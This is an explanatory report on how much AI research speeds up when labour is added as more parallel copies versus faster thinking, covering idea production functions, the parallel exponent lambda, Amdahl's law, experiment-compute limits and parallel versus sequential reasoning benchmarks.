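# Parallelization penalties when scaling the number of AI researchers

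## Background: researchers, speed and research output

A parallelization penalty is the amount by which research speeds up less than proportionally when more researchers work at the same time. Ten people working on a problem usually make faster progress than one, but rarely ten times faster. The size of this penalty has become important in forecasts of AI research because AI systems may eventually do the work of human AI researchers, and a company can run as many copies of such a system as its computers allow. Forecasters may ask, for example, how much faster an AI company's research would go if it could run 30 copies for every researcher it employs, each as capable as that researcher and thinking 30 times as fast.

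The figures come from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a study of what might happen once AI can fully automate AI research. Thirty times thirty is 900, so the company would have 900 times as much thinking available, but the study's simple economic model gives a speed-up of only about 15 times. The gap comes partly from the parallelization penalty and partly from a limited supply of computing power for experiments. The size of each effect depends on values the modeller has to choose.

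AI companies already face a small version of this question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision) throughout the day, often several at once. The company still expects overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments. By September 2026, its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this figure measures running time and doesn't directly measure discoveries. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic worked together on a single computer-checked proof.

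### More copies and faster copies

Thirty researchers working for a year provide 30 researcher-years of effort, as does one researcher working 30 times as fast for a year, but the fast researcher can do all of the work in sequence. The fast researcher finishes an ordinary year's work in about 12 days and can use what they learned when they start the second year's work. The thirty researchers all start at the same time with the same knowledge. If the fifth step of a project depends on the result of the fourth, nobody can begin the fifth until the fourth is finished, however many people are available.

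Increasing serial speed, meaning how fast one researcher or AI copy thinks and works, tends to raise research output more than increasing headcount by the same multiple. But a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast still has to wait for training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, which go only as fast as the chips allow. A forecaster who enters "900 times the labour" as a single number loses information, because it could describe either 900 copies at human speed or one copy at 900 times human speed.

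### Why a second copy of a finding is worth so little

In most of the economy, doubling all the inputs to production at least doubles output. A car company that wants twice as many cars can build an identical second factory and staff it with the same number of equally skilled workers. The second car is worth as much as the first, because two people cannot drive one car to different places at the same time.

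Economists call a good "rival" if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and "nonrival" if it does not. Ideas are nonrival. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gives the example of a computer chip: once engineers have the design, any number of factories can use it without anyone having to invent it again. This makes ideas unusually valuable, since a single discovery can serve everyone. It also means that discovering the same thing a second time adds almost nothing, though the second team may confirm that the first was right, which has some value.

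A car company can double its output by building a second, identical factory. Research has no such guaranteed minimum gain, because a second team that repeated everything the first team did would learn almost nothing extra. Trammell (2026) concludes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers speed up progress only to the extent that people can divide research into different useful tasks, carry them out at the same time, and combine the results.

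### Three ways to lose effort

Duplication is the most familiar source of loss. Two people looking for lost keys will find them sooner than one, but if they do not talk to each other, they may both check the same coat pockets, and the second check is wasted. Researchers also duplicate each other's work, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. They read the same papers and tend to find the same next steps attractive, so duplication can occur even when every researcher makes sensible choices.

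A team can usually reduce duplication to some degree by spending more time on organization, but this adds to the second source, coordination cost. In research, this cost includes the time spent dividing up the problem, reading what others have found, checking their work and combining it. AI agents also have to coordinate. The agents in the Anthropic experiment used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes, and Martin explains that earlier attempts at the proof failed when agents lost track of the state of the project.

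Better organization does little to reduce serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. The standard illustration, which Forethought also uses, is that nine women cannot make a baby in a month. Training an AI model is also serial, because each step of the computation starts from the result of the last. A company with more computing power can do more training runs at once, but Trammell notes that shortening any one of them takes a technological advance such as faster chips. The same holds for a line of research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last.

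People who estimate the penalty often combine these three losses into one number, but they don't always mean the same losses. Jones explains the number by duplication, while Forethought explains it with the pregnancy example, which is about serial depth. The source of a borrowed value matters because AI copies might find one of these problems much easier than humans do and another just as hard.

### The idea production function

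Most forecasts that put a number on the penalty start from an equation that economists developed to explain long-run growth, the idea production function. In the form most useful here it reads:

growth rate of A = constant × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. In Jones's work it stands for the stock of ideas in a whole economy, but in forecasts of AI research it usually stands for the quality of AI software. The growth rate of A is its proportional change over a period, such as 40% in a year. The constant sets the units and accounts for anything the other terms leave out.

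S is the number of researchers working at the same time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) suggests thinking of it as "scientists". The equation simplifies by treating researchers as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that, on this view, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, which is a good reason to be careful with the equation when an AI system is weaker or stronger than the humans it replaces. The simplification matters less when the copies are as capable as the researchers they replace.

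The parallel exponent, λ (lambda), determines the size of the parallelization penalty. Multiplying the number of researchers by some factor multiplies the pace of progress by that factor raised to the power λ. Suppose a company goes from 10 researchers to 100. If λ is 1, progress is 10 times as fast and there is no penalty. If λ is 0.5, progress is only 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as fast. Going from 100 researchers to 1,000 multiplies the pace by about 3.2 again, so a hundredfold increase in staff yields a tenfold increase in speed. With λ at 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its pace.

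A lower λ means a larger penalty, and if λ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing. The equation also assumes that λ stays the same no matter how large S becomes, so each tenfold increase in S brings the same proportional gain, without limit. Trammell doubts this and argues that today's tools set a maximum on how much research effort a field can absorb at once.

The last symbol, β (beta), is the difficulty exponent. It describes how much harder further improvement becomes as technology advances. Jones compares research to fishing in a pond: if the pond holds only 100 fish, each catch may make the next one harder. AI research has already landed some of its easy fish. Tadepalli mentions the discovery that models learn better when developers remove duplicated text from their training data, a gain that nobody can make a second time. There is an opposing effect, since past discoveries also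 give researchers better tools, and β is what remains after netting one against the other. (Jones writes the equation for the number of new ideas instead of the growth rate, with an exponent φ on A. Dividing both sides by A turns his version into the one above, with β equal to 1 − φ.)

λ and β are easy to confuse because both make progress slower than a simple headcount would suggest. For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while research effort, which Bloom and colleagues measured as industry research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, rose by a factor of 18. For growth to stay steady in the equation, the rise in S^λ must have offset the fall in A^(−β). If λ is 1, a β of about 0.19 fits the record, which means that each doubling in the number of transistors raised the effort needed for the same growth by about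 14%. If λ is 0.5, S^λ rose only 4.2-fold, and a β of about 0.10 fits equally well.

The chip record alone therefore cannot reveal the parallelization penalty. The two fits also imply very different effects from a sudden increase in researchers. If the chip industry had suddenly gained ten times as many, A would not have changed at first, so β would not yet have mattered. The pace of progress would have jumped tenfold under the first pair of values and 3.2-fold under the second. A sudden arrival of AI copies would be an event of this kind, which is why λ matters so much for the initial speed-up. The difficulty exponent, β, would matter more later, as the easier improvements ran out.

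### Software progress and experiment compute

AI systems improve partly because developers use more computing power, or compute, and partly because they use it better. The second part, called software progress, covers better algorithms and training data, methods for refining a model after its main training, and scaffolding, the surrounding code that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages. One way to measure software progress is by how much compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, estimates that this amount has recently fallen by roughly a factor of three per year. Software progress is the part that automated researchers could speed up most directly, since a company can adopt a better algorithm on the chips it already owns, without waiting for new factories.

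To find better algorithms, researchers also have to test their ideas by training models. The computing power they use for this is called experiment compute, and it is separate from the compute that runs the AI researchers themselves. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs automated researchers. Forethought includes experiment compute but holds it constant while the number of AI researchers grows.

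Under that assumption, a company that replaces each human with 30 copies leaves each copy with a thirtieth of the experiment compute that the human had. Even if the copies coordinate perfectly and never repeat one another's work, they will run short of experiments. This loss is separate from the parallelization penalty and needs its own exponent. Forethought's model uses the labour share, α (alpha), which sets how much research input rises when thinking increases but experiment compute does not. A forecaster who finds a figure for "diminishing returns to more researchers" therefore needs to know whether compute grew along with the researchers. If the figure already includes a shortage of compute, a forecast that also applies α will count that shortage twice.

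## Defining the penalty before estimating it

Published figures for the parallelization penalty differ in more than how they treat compute. Two forecasters can both write down 0.6 and still disagree about what doubling the researchers would do. One figure may describe the pace of research and the other its eventual results, or one may apply to headcount and the other to a company's total research spending. Anyone borrowing a figure should check five things.

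| What to check | What the figure may be | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does it cover? | λ on all research inputs, λ on labour alone, or the combined exponent p = λα | Find out whether experiment compute grew along with the researchers |
| Pace or results? | An immediate change in the pace of progress, or the long-run response to cumulative effort (r) | A value well above 1 is usually r |
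| Over what range? | An average from a small team upwards, or the marginal value for the next increase | Look for the size of the team at the start |
| Which way does it count? | The exponent itself, a deduction from 1, or a percentage shortfall | See whether a higher number makes research faster or slower |
| More workers or faster ones? | A gain in headcount, or a gain in serial speed | Look for the words "parallel" and "serial"; many sources use neither |

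### Which inputs the exponent covers

Forethought's study uses λ in two ways. The equation behind its simulation combines researchers (S) and experiment compute (C) into a single research input, and λ applies to the combination:

growth rate of A = constant × (S^α × C^(1−α))^λ × A^(−β)

When the study estimates the first jump in speed from automation, it applies λ only to the number of researchers working in parallel:

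growth rate of A = constant × (S^λ)^α × C^(1−α) × A^(−β)

If compute stays fixed, extra researchers have the same effect in both equations, because S has the combined exponent p = λα in each. With Forethought's median values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α, p is 0.3, and doubling the researchers raises the pace by 23%. The equations give different answers if compute grows too. Doubling both inputs raises the pace by 52% if λ applies to both inputs and by 74% if it applies only to labour.

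A paper's symbols don't reliably show which quantity it means. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, uses α for "diminishing returns to more labor" and ζ (zeta) for the returns to compute. METR's α is p in the notation used here, and its assumptions put it between roughly 0.1 and 0.35. Suppose α is 0.2 and ζ is 0.7, which fits METR's ranges. Someone who applies λ to all inputs would add the two and get a λ of 0.9, with a labour share of 0.22. Someone who applies λ to labour alone would get a λ of 0.67, with a labour share of 0.3. Both readings describe the same model and give the same forecast, so people who report λ as 0.9 and 0.67 may not disagree about research. Copying the 0.2 into a forecast as λ and then multiplying it by a labour share would be a mistake, because the 0.2 already includes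 the labour share.

### Pace, range and direction

The combined exponent p is the number of times the pace of progress would double if the number of researchers doubled overnight. The returns to research, r, is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought explains that 200 people working for a year supply twice the cumulative effort of 100 people working for a year. With the study's median values, r is 1.2. Doubling the researchers makes progress 1.23 times as fast right away, while doubling all the effort ever spent makes the software about 2.3 times as good. People call both numbers "returns" to research, but only p measures the initial speed-up.

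The range over which λ is measured matters because λ may not be constant. If a field grows from one researcher to 1,000, with a λ of 0.8 for the first tenfold increase, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third, labour's contribution rises 63-fold, as it would with a constant λ of 0.6. But a company that already employs 1,000 researchers would add its AI copies where λ is 0.4 or lower. Thirty times as many researchers would then multiply labour's contribution by at most 3.9, not the 7.7 implied by the average λ. If Trammell is right that today's tools limit how much effort a field can absorb, the marginal value of λ eventually falls to zero.

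The word "penalty" can also mislead because a bigger number often means a smaller loss. In 2023, Tom Davidson built a model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy of how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. The model's "R&D parallelization penalty" setting is the exponent itself. At 0.7, doubling research effort multiplies its contribution by 1.6. A user who mistook 0.7 for a deduction from 1 would enter an exponent of 0.3 and get 1.2.

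A percentage, such as "a 50% parallelization loss", is harder to convert to λ because the reader also needs to know how much larger the team became. With λ at 0.7, a doubled team falls 19% short of proportional gains, and a team ten times as large falls 50% short.

### Parallel and serial uplift

Many current estimates express AI's effect on research as an "uplift", the multiple by which AI makes researchers more productive. METR researcher Kwa (2026) distinguishes two kinds. A serial uplift of 3 is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times as fast, while a parallel uplift of 3 is as useful as having three times as many researchers, which is less useful.

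The exponent λ converts one into the other, if it applies to labour alone:

serial uplift = (parallel uplift)^λ

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a λ of about 0.5 in its model of AI progress, so the serial uplift is roughly the square root of the parallel uplift. Its median estimate for coding at leading AI companies around the start of 2026 was a parallel uplift of 1.8, which is equivalent to having 80% more software engineers or to having the existing engineers work about 34% faster.

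A 2026 update to the AI Futures Project's forecasts describes coding uplift as a speed-up factor but doesn't specify whether it is parallel or serial. One author's median estimates are 2 for the present and 20 for the point at which AI can fully automate coding. The group's full model gives 32 for that point in its median case. Under the square-root rule, having 32 times as many engineers is equivalent to having engineers work 5.7 times as fast, whereas having them work 32 times as fast is equivalent to having 1,024 times as many. The model calculates uplift from the total coding labour of humans and AI agents, which suggests that the uplift is parallel. But the evidence for the present estimate includes a survey of Anthropic's staff about their own productivity, and an engineer who reports getting four times as much done is describing something closer to serial uplift.

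Kwa explicitly estimates serial uplift, and puts the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5. The estimate is based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and allows for some of the new code being less valuable. A colleague at METR thinks wordier and less useful code could undo the argument that the uplift exceeds 2. If λ is 0.5, a serial uplift of 2.5 is equivalent to having 6.25 times as many researchers. Research as a whole would speed up by less than 2.5 times, because experiments need compute. Kwa cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the overall pace might rise with serial labour to the power 0.55, which would make research about 1.7 times as fast. The figures 2.5, 6.25 and 1.7 could each be reported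 as "the speed-up from AI".

Measuring serial rather than parallel labour can reverse a trend. In the average run of METR's timelines model, compute per human or AI coder falls as automation adds workers. But once METR applies the exponents for diminishing returns, the ratio of compute to labour rises, because so little of the added parallel labour translates into serial labour.

### Should a penalty on headcount reduce a gain in speed?

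Davidson's 2023 model raises the whole output of its research equations to the power of the penalty before adding it to the running total of research. One reader noticed that this seemed to penalize more than parallel work. Suppose AI takes over coding, which used to fill half of the research cycle, so the same number of researchers now work twice as fast. The reader asked why a penalty for parallel work should apply when nobody has joined the team.

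The objection seems right about duplication and coordination. The company still divides its work among the same number of people, and they have no more colleagues to keep up with than before. They may spend more of their time waiting for experiments, but that is a reason to apply α, not λ. With the penalty set at 0.7, the model would put the team's gain at 1.6, whereas the reader's reasoning gives 2.

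One can keep λ on the whole research input without making this error by first converting speed into an equivalent number of copies. Forethought's simulation does this for improvements in AI software, by counting an improvement as one doubling if it helps research as much as doubling the number of parallel copies would, even if it actually makes each copy faster or smarter. The same conversion matters for Forethought's 30 copies per researcher, each 30 times as fast. With λ at 0.6, working 30 times as fast is worth as much as having 30^(1/0.6), or about 290, times as many copies. The equivalent workforce is therefore about 8,700 times the original, not 900 times. Entering 8,700 with a p of 0.3 gives the study's speed-up of 15, while entering 900 with the same exponent gives only 7.7.

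### Why growth data do not settle λ

Even with the definition settled, growth records like the one for computer chips cannot supply a value. With the labour share added to the equation, steady growth at constant compute requires:

λα × growth rate of S = β × growth rate of A

Dividing the growth of A by the growth of S gives r = λα/β. The data therefore determine r but not the separate values of λ, α and β. Economists call this an identification problem, and more observations of the same kind don't solve it.

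The table below compares Forethought's median values with another set that fits the same growth record. The labour share is 0.5 in both columns.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 | λ = 0.9, β = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined exponent, p | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Immediate speed-up from 30 times as many copies | 2.8 times | 4.6 times |
| Fall in software's doubling time after ten doublings | 29% | 41% |

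In both columns r exceeds 1, so progress accelerates once AI improvements feed back into research. But the copies give a much larger initial boost when λ is 0.9, and the acceleration is also quicker. (The last row assumes that r stays at 1.2 throughout. Forethought expects it to fall as software approaches its limits.)

Separating λ from β would require a sudden change in the number of researchers, which steady growth doesn't provide. Forethought instead draws r and p independently from ranges of plausible values and lets β adjust, so a high p comes with a high β. This is reasonable because its best evidence concerns r, but the range for p is then a matter of judgement, and Forethought acknowledges that it knows of no good evidence on λ. The range for p is 0.15 to 0.6, which corresponds to a λ between 0.3 and 1.2 if the labour share is 0.5. The top of that range would mean that parallel researchers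 help each other more than they hinder each other.

The evidence on r is weak. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* has its best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record the tests they run and the playing strength each change adds. The estimate of r there is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 remains possible. In four other areas, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, the central estimates exceed 1. But Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement for each of these, in effect a single data point, so it could not test whether the equation fitted. Forethought starts from an Epoch estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusts it for factors such as better capabilities and fixed compute. The adjustments raise the estimate to 4 before bringing it down to 1.2. These changes are large compared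 with the gap between 1.2 and the important threshold of 1.

A later analysis by Epoch AI researchers found problems with measuring both the input and the output in this ratio. For language models, they first measured research input by counting papers on language processing, which misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature from computer vision. They then tried OpenAI's staff numbers and computing budget, which miss the academic research that OpenAI builds on. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r. For output, they had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models, which work through problems at length before answering, may have sped up that improvement.

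Compute adds a larger uncertainty. The same researchers estimated from OpenAI's spending that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third, whereas Forethought put labour's share at one-half. If compute stopped growing while AI labour multiplied, they would divide their estimates of r by three, which would put all of them below 1. They also noted that some earlier estimates had put the exponent on research inputs above 1, which would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They blamed limited data and hoped that the ratio could still be estimated even though its separate parts could not.

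## Comparing more copies with faster thinking

Ten researchers can't beat one researcher who has the same knowledge and abilities and works ten times as fast. The fast researcher can imitate the team by taking turns, spending a tenth of each hour on each person's task. By the end of the day, all ten tasks will be as far along as the team would have taken them. The fast researcher will also know everything learned from all ten tasks, while the team's members would have to spend time telling each other.

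A team of ordinary researchers can't match one researcher who thinks ten times as fast when each step depends on the one before. If a proof has ten steps that must be done in order, and each takes an ordinary researcher a day, the fast researcher finishes in one day while the team takes ten.

The argument only works if everything speeds up, which training runs don't. It also assumes that one mind can think of everything the ten would have. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. A single Einstein working a hundred times as fast would have had the same blind spots. These blind spots matter less when the alternative is ten copies of one AI model, since today's copies share most of theirs too.

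### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer has limited value if part of the job has to run in sequence. If one worker must do a fraction f of the job alone, and n workers can share the rest equally, then:

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/n)

As n grows, the speed-up approaches 1/f. If 5% of a job won't divide, no number of workers can do it more than 20 times as fast as one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people who direct AI agents, with human judgement as the part that won't divide. It also notes a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which says that people can use extra workers to take on a bigger job in the same time. A company with a thousand AI researchers might investigate hundreds more questions each year even if it can't answer any one of them much sooner.

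Critics have used Amdahl's law to object to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI eventually makes AI research 25 times as fast, then 250, then 2,000. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* argues that AI must accelerate almost every detail of the work to reach these speeds, including cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of that essay, gives an example with 200 activities. If AI gives little help with ten of them, and those ten make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast.

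That limit applies if AI can't do the ten activities well or if they consist of waiting, but not merely because they are hard to divide. An AI system that does them as well as a person but 30 times as fast will finish them in a thirtieth of the time, even if extra copies don't help. The *AI 2027* milestone for the 25-fold speed-up already assumes a system that can do the best human researcher's job, but faster. The essay's author later agreed that the objection depended mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones.

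One commenter used pure mathematics as a test case because it has no experiments to wait for. If a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians worked at 1,000 times human speed, the commenter would expect progress to be more than 1,000 times as fast. Speed alone should make it 1,000 times as fast, since each step of reasoning would take a thousandth of the time.

### Total work and the longest chain

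Amdahl's formula divides a job into a part that splits perfectly and a part that doesn't split at all. Most projects are a web of tasks, some of which have to wait for others. Computer scientists describe such a web with two numbers. The work, W, is the time one worker would need to do everything. The serial depth, D, set by the longest chain of dependent tasks, is the time the job would take with unlimited workers. With n workers, the time needed, T, lies within these limits:

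max(W/n, D) ≤ T ≤ W/n + D

Lecture slides from MIT derive both limits. The lower limit holds because n workers can do at most n days of work in a day, and extra workers can't shorten the longest chain. The upper limit assumes that nobody sits idle while a task is ready to start. There can be at most W/n days on which all n workers are busy, because by then all the work is done. On any other day somebody is idle, so every available task must already have a worker, and the longest remaining chain gets a day shorter. There can be at most D such days. Course notes from SJSU (San José State University) trace the result to a theorem that Brent published in 1974.

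Suppose a research project has 10,000 researcher-days of work and a longest chain of 200 days.

| Team | Time needed | Speed-up over one ordinary researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 researcher | 10,000 days | 1 |
| 10 researchers | 1,000 to 1,200 days | 8 to 10 times |
| 100 researchers | 200 to 300 days | 33 to 50 times |
| 1,000 researchers | 200 to 210 days | 48 to 50 times |
| 100 researchers at double speed | 100 to 150 days | 67 to 100 times |
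| 1 researcher at 100 times the speed | 100 days | 100 times |

A company that already has 100 people on this project gains more by doubling their speed than by hiring 900 more. Adding people can make the project at most W/D = 50 times as fast as it would be with one researcher. Course notes from NYU call W/D the "parallelism" of a job.

The example also shows why a single λ may not describe a project at every size. Going from one researcher to ten speeds this project up at least 8.3-fold, so λ is 0.92 or more over that range, but going from 100 to 1,000 speeds it up by half at most, so λ is below 0.18. λ falls this much even though the example assumes no duplicated work, no coordination overhead and a complete list of tasks from the start, advantages that real research teams don't have.

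### Is the tree of AI discoveries wide or deep?

Nobody knows W or D for a research field in advance, and people who disagree about automated research often guess differently about D. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment by Greenblatt and Lifland, described the debate as a clash of intuitions. Some people picture a deep, narrow tree of discoveries, in which extra workers barely affect the pace. Others picture a wide tree, in which a company that can pay for the computing power can get around any slow step. The commenter proposed building simple models of such trees. Greenblatt doubted that the models would add much to the evidence from how parallel AI research already is and what economists have typically found.

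If 10,000 researcher-days of work contain a chain of 2,000 days that must be done in order, then 1,000 researchers can be at most five times as fast as one. If the longest chain is only 20 days, they are at least 333 times as fast. Thinking ten times as fast would help equally in both cases, so long as the chain consists of thinking. The dispute over the tree's shape therefore matters more for the value of copies than for the value of speed.

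Extra workers can sometimes get around a slow step by guessing its result. While one team runs an experiment, two others can prepare the next step, one assuming that the experiment succeeds and the other that it fails. If every step has two possible results, each added step roughly doubles the work. Doing ten steps in the time of one takes 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512, or 1,023, pieces of work at once, and doing eleven takes 2,047. Researchers who can predict most results need far fewer guesses, so good judgement partly offsets the delay from having many steps in sequence.

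Trammell considers the extreme case of trying every possible AI model at once and picking the best. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, storing all the combinations would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Better tools are a more practical way to make a tree shallower. Trammell's example is a robot factory with a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes in parallel, instead of one after another on the real production line.

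AI research probably has some branches that can be explored in parallel and others that depend on earlier results. A company can test hundreds of small changes to a training method at the same time, but a method for refining a finished model may depend on what that model turns out to be good at.

### Experiments that take as long as before

Part of the longest chain is waiting, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. Suppose training runs take up half of the 200-day chain in the example. A team that thinks twice as fast still needs at least 150 days, with 50 for thinking and 100 for the runs. If it thinks ten times as fast, the minimum falls to 110 days, and it stays above 100 however fast the team thinks.

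The largest training runs take months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that on this trend the longest would last a full year around 2029 (90% confidence interval 2026 to 2036). On the same trend, the longest runs of late 2026 would last roughly four to six months. Epoch AI found slower growth among notable models since 2010, with runs getting an average of 1.2 times longer each year.

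Adding chips can shorten a run by processing more data in each step, but the chips then have to exchange more results. One commenter on the slow-corporations post argued that, for this reason, ten times as many chips generally won't make a run ten times as fast.

Most experiments are much smaller. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a future company that can train a model of roughly GPT-4's quality in a week on 100 H100s, a type of AI chip. But even a small experiment can contain a long chain of sequential steps. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve programming problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever worked. Once the model's answers averaged about 100,000 tokens (word fragments), one training step took around four hours on 256 chips. Each step starts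 from the model produced by the previous step, so the steps can't run in parallel, and 100 of them at that pace would take more than two weeks.

A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes about 17 minutes to write 100,000. If an AI researcher spent that long planning each four-hour experiment, thinking ten times as fast would save 15 minutes per cycle, or 6%. Faster text generation would also shorten the experiment itself, because the model spends part of each training step writing its answers. It would shorten an ordinary training run much less, because there the model learns from existing text.

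Fast researchers can use the waiting time to think harder about what to try next, though another commenter on the slow-corporations post tentatively expects steeply diminishing returns to this. Fast researchers can also run shorter experiments with smaller models, but ideas that work in small models often fail in larger ones. A third commenter guesses that developers usually test new training algorithms with at least a hundredth of the final run's compute. How much these adjustments help depends on how well labour can substitute for experiment compute.

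### What speed costs

A company with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running more AI researchers and running fewer, faster ones. In Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario, an AI researcher working at 50 times human speed needs about ten H100s, and one working at human speed needs a fifth of an H100. Two million chips could therefore run 200,000 fast researchers or 10 million slow ones. With λ at 0.6, the fast group would supply 4.8 times as much effective labour as the slow group.

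Those figures overstate the advantage of faster thinking in two ways. The factor of 50 includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, plus an allowance for better coordination, so the thinking itself is at most about 17 times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland also explicitly ignore the efficiency gained by running AI more slowly, which can be large.

Running many copies of a model together is efficient because they can share each read of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that encode what it has learned. A chip has to read the weights from memory to produce a token, but it can use the same read to compute the next token for many copies. In a large batch, though, each copy has to wait while the chip processes the others. To make each copy faster, the operator can run smaller batches or split the model across more chips, which then spend more of their time exchanging data. Both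 methods use more computing power per token.

For example, suppose reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds and each copy in the batch adds 0.1 milliseconds. With 200 copies, a round takes 30 milliseconds, so each copy writes 33 tokens a second and the chip produces about 6,700 in total. With ten copies, a round takes 11 milliseconds, so each copy writes 91 tokens a second, but the chip produces only about 910 in total. Each copy is 2.7 times as fast, but each token uses 7.3 times as much chip time.

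The faster arrangement is worthwhile only if λ is below about 0.34. If λ is 0.6, having a twentieth as many copies cuts their contribution 6-fold, which outweighs the gain in speed. More generally, doubling the speed of each copy is worthwhile if it multiplies the compute per copy by less than 2^(1/λ), which is 3.2 when λ is 0.6 and 4 when λ is 0.5. The more severe the parallelization penalty, the more a company should favor fewer, faster copies over more, slower ones.

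Long chains of reasoning also take more compute per token, even at an unchanged speed, because models usually compare each new token with all the earlier ones. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) concludes that several parallel branches can often produce more tokens than one long chain for the same compute.

### One long chain of reasoning or many attempts

In the time ten copies at normal speed each write a chain of reasoning, one copy thinking ten times as fast can write a chain ten times as long. Researchers can therefore compare speed with copies on a small scale by giving a model a fixed number of tokens, used either for one long chain or for several independent attempts. These tests leave out communication between copies, which matters for teams of interacting agents.

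Tasks with many dependent steps favour one long chain of reasoning over many short ones. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) explains that the models that run best on modern chips do most of the computation for each token in parallel, which limits how many steps in a row they can carry out internally. Writing out the reasoning lets them carry out more. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) found cases in which one long chain has an exponential advantage over many short ones at working out whether points in a network are connected. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models had to carry out a long series of simple steps. A majority vote among parallel answers helped only slightly, while using a similar number of tokens for written reasoning helped a great deal.

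Parallel attempts do better when a task has several possible approaches and the model may start with a bad one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, using total budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens.

| Benchmark | Type of task | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
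|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

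Splitting the budget across several runs helped most on the two sets of questions, where it helped at small budgets. In the other three benchmarks, the models ran code and built on the results, as an AI researcher would, and splitting the budget helped only once each run was long enough to make progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting it. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one, although the test used only 12 problems.

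The scores for ten runs are generous because they count a problem as solved if any run solved it, while a research team has to work out which of its ten answers is right. When Zhang and colleagues had a model make eight attempts at each programming problem, at least one attempt was correct for about 54% of problems, but selecting an answer with the model's own checks gave a correct one for only 48%.

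Long chains of reasoning often fail because the model stops trying new approaches. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent attempts beat repeated revision on competition mathematics and coding. They ruled out text length as the main cause, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code didn't reduce accuracy. But successive answers in a chain were unusually similar, and on one problem a model gave the same wrong answer twice in a row with nearly identical reasoning. However, the comparison matched the number of answers, not the number of tokens, and the models did much less reasoning before each revision than before a fresh attempt. *ParaThinker* (2025) traces some of these failures to the first few tokens of a chain, which can commit a model to a poor approach. *Towards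 Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) concludes that getting stuck on the same answers is common across methods that build on earlier attempts.

Results also depend on how researchers lengthen the chain. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), parallel attempts with a budget of 16,000 tokens were about 22% and 47% more accurate than two methods of extending a single chain. But in *The Sequential Edge* (2025), which used graduate-level science questions, refining answers beat parallel attempts by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points at budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

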